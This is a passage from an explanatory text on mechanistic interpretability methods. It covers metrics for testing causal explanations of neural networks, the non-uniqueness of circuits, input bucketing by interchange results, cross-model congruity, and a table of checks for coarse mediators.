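Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and functional metrics compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic metrics, which include probes, compare what the internal states contain. Causal metrics compare the results of interventions. A metric passed if it gave a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and an incorrect one an error of at least 0.15.

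The causal metrics were the most reliable. Many others applied to only a few systems, and some gave high errors to correct explanations. The best performer was the researchers' own *causal abstraction error* (CAE). In the notation of exact transformations, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_\mu)),\; \mathrm{Solve}(H_\nu)\big)\Big]$$

Here *μ* is an intervention on the detailed system *L*, *ν* is the matching intervention on the simple model *H*, and *D* measures how far apart the results are. One variant first chooses *ν*, such as "set the carry to 0", and then draws *μ* from the low-level states that count as a carry of 0. This samples different ways of setting the same macro-variable, which the cholesterol trials did not do. CAE also checks intermediate variables and can set several variables at once. It adds random noise to the variables that the explanation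 leaves out, which should have no effect if those variables are irrelevant.

Six further tests used small systems with subtle errors. In each, the wrong explanation matched the system on ordinary inputs or failed only under particular interventions.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without noise on omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits a variable that affects the outcome | Missed | Missed | Detected |
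| 2. Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Gets an intermediate value wrong and compensates later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. Claims that *m* affects the output when it doesn't | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. Gives the wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. Claims that *m* doesn't affect the output when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

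In case 2, the system computes "*m* or (exactly one of *a* and *b*)", but the explanation ignores *a* and *b*. These two variables are always equal in ordinary runs, so the backup path has no effect and goes unnoticed until someone changes one of them. Backup attention heads pose the same problem for anyone who tests only the heads inside a proposed circuit.

In case 3, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3. The wrong model has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = 2*m*/3 + 3. Copying *m* from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 gives *z* = 13 in both, so IIA shows no error. Setting *m* to 6 directly gives *z* = 9 in the system and *z* = 7 in the model. But the model becomes correct if the translation multiplies the system's *m* by 1.5, so it is wrong only if the researcher has also claimed which low-level value stands for which high-level one. An ordinary interchange intervention tests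 a weaker claim because it only copies a value from one run to another.

IIA detected the error in case 5 and missed the one in case 6, the opposite of what its definition suggests. Interchange interventions copy only values that occur in real runs, so they shouldn't reveal the error in case 5, which concerns a value that never occurs. They should reveal the error in case 6, because copying *m* changes the system's output but not the model's. The benchmark's implementation or its noise may explain this, so the fact that IIA detected only two of the six errors is weaker evidence against it than it appears.

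In case 5, the noise test also raised the error of the correct explanation, because the noise sometimes pushed the system into states that no input produces. Noise in a language model could likewise trigger dormant mechanisms. Filling the omitted components with their values from other prompts would reduce this risk.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose an incorrect explanation, but rare errors need more. If an explanation fails on a share *p* of interventions, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* random tries is

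$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Reaching a 95% chance of finding the error at least once takes 29 tries if *p* is 10% and 299 if *p* is 1%. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern with ranking transformers of different sizes. The number of tries depended on how rare the error was, and for equally rare errors, the transformer's size made no difference.

The benchmark is good evidence that matching outputs isn't enough, but it doesn't show that CAE would work on a language model. The same researchers designed the metric and the tests. On most of the ten systems, the explanation omits nothing, so the evidence for the noise test comes mainly from cases 1 and 2. Only one system is a neural network, and the correct translations were available from the start. In a language model, researchers usually have to learn the translation, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation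 could still pass.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

A metric can reject many wrong explanations and still accept several that contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

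Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Neither strategy led to a unique answer:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations as logic gates.
- Several algorithms reached an IIA of 100% on the same network.
- A single algorithm reached 100% in several different places.

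Méloux and colleagues searched for algorithms in sets of ordinary neurons, so non-uniqueness doesn't require a flexible alignment map. It also doesn't come only from describing one mechanism in more or less detail, because they kept the behaviour and the type of simplification fixed. They counted two explanations as incompatible only if the algorithms differed or the same algorithm was located in different places.

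Redundancy is one way a network can have more than one perfect circuit. Suppose two neurons both compute XOR, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network answers true if their sum is above 0.5. Either neuron still produces the right answer when the other is set to zero, so there are two perfect one-neuron circuits.

Non-uniqueness therefore undermines claims to have found *the* circuit or *the* algorithm, and plans that depend on having found every copy of a mechanism. The measurements are unaffected. If patching a group of heads changes the answer, it still does so after someone finds another group with the same effect, and an algorithm that fails its interchange tests under a given alignment still fails them. Any explanation that passes its tests may be good enough for predicting or controlling the network in the tested conditions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view,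 stricter criteria, and the option of requiring several kinds of evidence at once.

It is hard to say how common the problem is in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests can separate rival explanations. Richer tasks allow more tests, but larger networks contain far more candidate circuits.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation fails

An explanation can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and an average IIA does not show which. Suppose a network computes "(A and B) or C", and a researcher claims that some site holds the final answer when it holds only C. "A and B" is true for two of the eight possible inputs.

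After an interchange, the network combines "A and B" from the base with C from the source. If the researcher's claim is right, the network should then give the source's answer. The matches for all 64 ordered pairs of inputs are as follows.

| | Base with "A and B" false | Base with "A and B" true |
|---|---|---|
| Source with "A and B" false | 36 of 36 | 6 of 12 |
| Source with "A and B" true | 6 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

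The IIA is 52/64, or 81%. The 12 failures are exactly the pairs in which C is false in the source and the two inputs have different values of "A and B". The percentage alone does not distinguish this pattern from noise.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this kind of analysis into a general method.

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a site for the hypothesised variable, for instance with distributed alignment search (DAS).
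3. Exchange the site's value between every pair of inputs, and connect two inputs if the result matches the hypothesis in both directions. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs have a connection.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the same formula, where A, B and C were comparisons between tokens. DAS found a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold the answer. Its IIA was about 78%, close to the 81% in the example. The method then sorted the inputs by whether "A and B" was true or false, which suggested splitting the answer into two variables, "A and B" and C. A second round split "A and B" into A and B. Together, the splits recovered the formula as written, "(A and B) or C", rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

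Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but a person still has to recognise what distinguishes the buckets. That is easy when the researcher wrote the formula and can label every input with A, B and C. When the mechanism is unknown, the buckets are only a clue to how it works.

High accuracy inside a bucket can also be uninformative. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so every exchange within that bucket should leave the output unchanged, and an intervention with no effect would score 100%. The same objection applies to the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which tested whether a learned subspace held the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Exchanging one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language, so these high scores don't show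 that the subspace holds it. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

A more informative result comes from Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements. Positions differ within the main bucket, so an intervention with no effect couldn't have produced the match.

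Earlier work had found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand. The new method found it from the connections alone, and the pattern held on unseen prompts. A classifier given only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. Testing on unseen prompts matters because researchers could otherwise inflate the score by dropping failures after seeing them. The method requires many runs, since exchanging values between all pairs of 512 prompts takes 261,632 interventions.

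### Comparing explanations across models

Researchers sometimes need to know whether two models work the same way, for example so they can study a small model in place of a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require stating either model's algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

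Nobody can list all such networks, so the test creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, the variant should win only about half the time. With two comparisons in each of *n* rounds and *s* wins for the variants, the score is

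$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In ten rounds, 20 wins out of 20 give a congruity of 0 and 10 wins give 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

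On the indirect object task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The test also requires a circuit as a starting point, so if several circuits fit, the choice could affect which variants count as the same algorithm.

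### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can also claim more than a sound experiment supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question, using the example of a model that refuses some requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
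| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works for other requests |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. Common examples of such wording were "encodes" and "the circuit" in reports of patching experiments. They note that these words may be conventions of the field, so the figure doesn't mean half of the findings are wrong.

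If patching a group of heads makes the model refuse, the group is sufficient for refusal. This doesn't show that the group is necessary, because the model may have other ways to refuse. Whether it is necessary on a given prompt depends on what the researcher holds fixed, as with the name mover heads and their backups.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a fully specified change to one run, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that change. It is harder to answer questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused a less polite but otherwise identical request. If politeness and topic always vary together in the data, nobody can separate their effects, whatever the size of the mediator.

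How much detail researchers need also depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, without a unique meaning for each coordinate in it, while editing a single fact requires the individual elements. A coarse mediator could therefore be good enough for steering but too coarse for editing a fact.

### Checks for a coarse mediator

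The checks a mediator needs to pass depend on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer a model can skip the checks on how the model works on ordinary inputs, but still has to test the mediator on new inputs and look for side effects. A claim about the model's own algorithm requires all the checks, and passing them still wouldn't rule out other explanations.

| Check | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
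| Include interventions whose predicted answer differs from both the base's and the source's | The mediator is so large that it copies the whole answer |
| Set the same high-level value from many different sources | The macro-variable is ambiguous, like total cholesterol |
| Report accuracy by type of input, and compare it with an intervention that does nothing | The average hides systematic failures, or success requires no effect |
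| Test on names, templates and tasks absent from training | The alignment map has memorised its examples |
| Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model | The map performs the computation itself |
| Repeat the search for false variables and rival algorithms | The map has built a parasite feature, or the method would accept almost any hypothesis |
| Test intermediate variables as well as the output | Errors inside the explanation cancel out |
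| Change the components that the explanation leaves out | The explanation omits a cause or a backup path |
| Patch the parts separately and together, in intact and altered runs | Interaction effects make the group's effect depend on the rest of the model |
| Remove the mediator while holding possible backups fixed | The model doesn't rely on the mediator in ordinary runs |
| Compare with random groups of equal size, and measure unrelated abilities | The intervention causes general damage |
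| Compare patched activations with ordinary ones along the mediator's own coordinates | The effect comes from an off-distribution activation |
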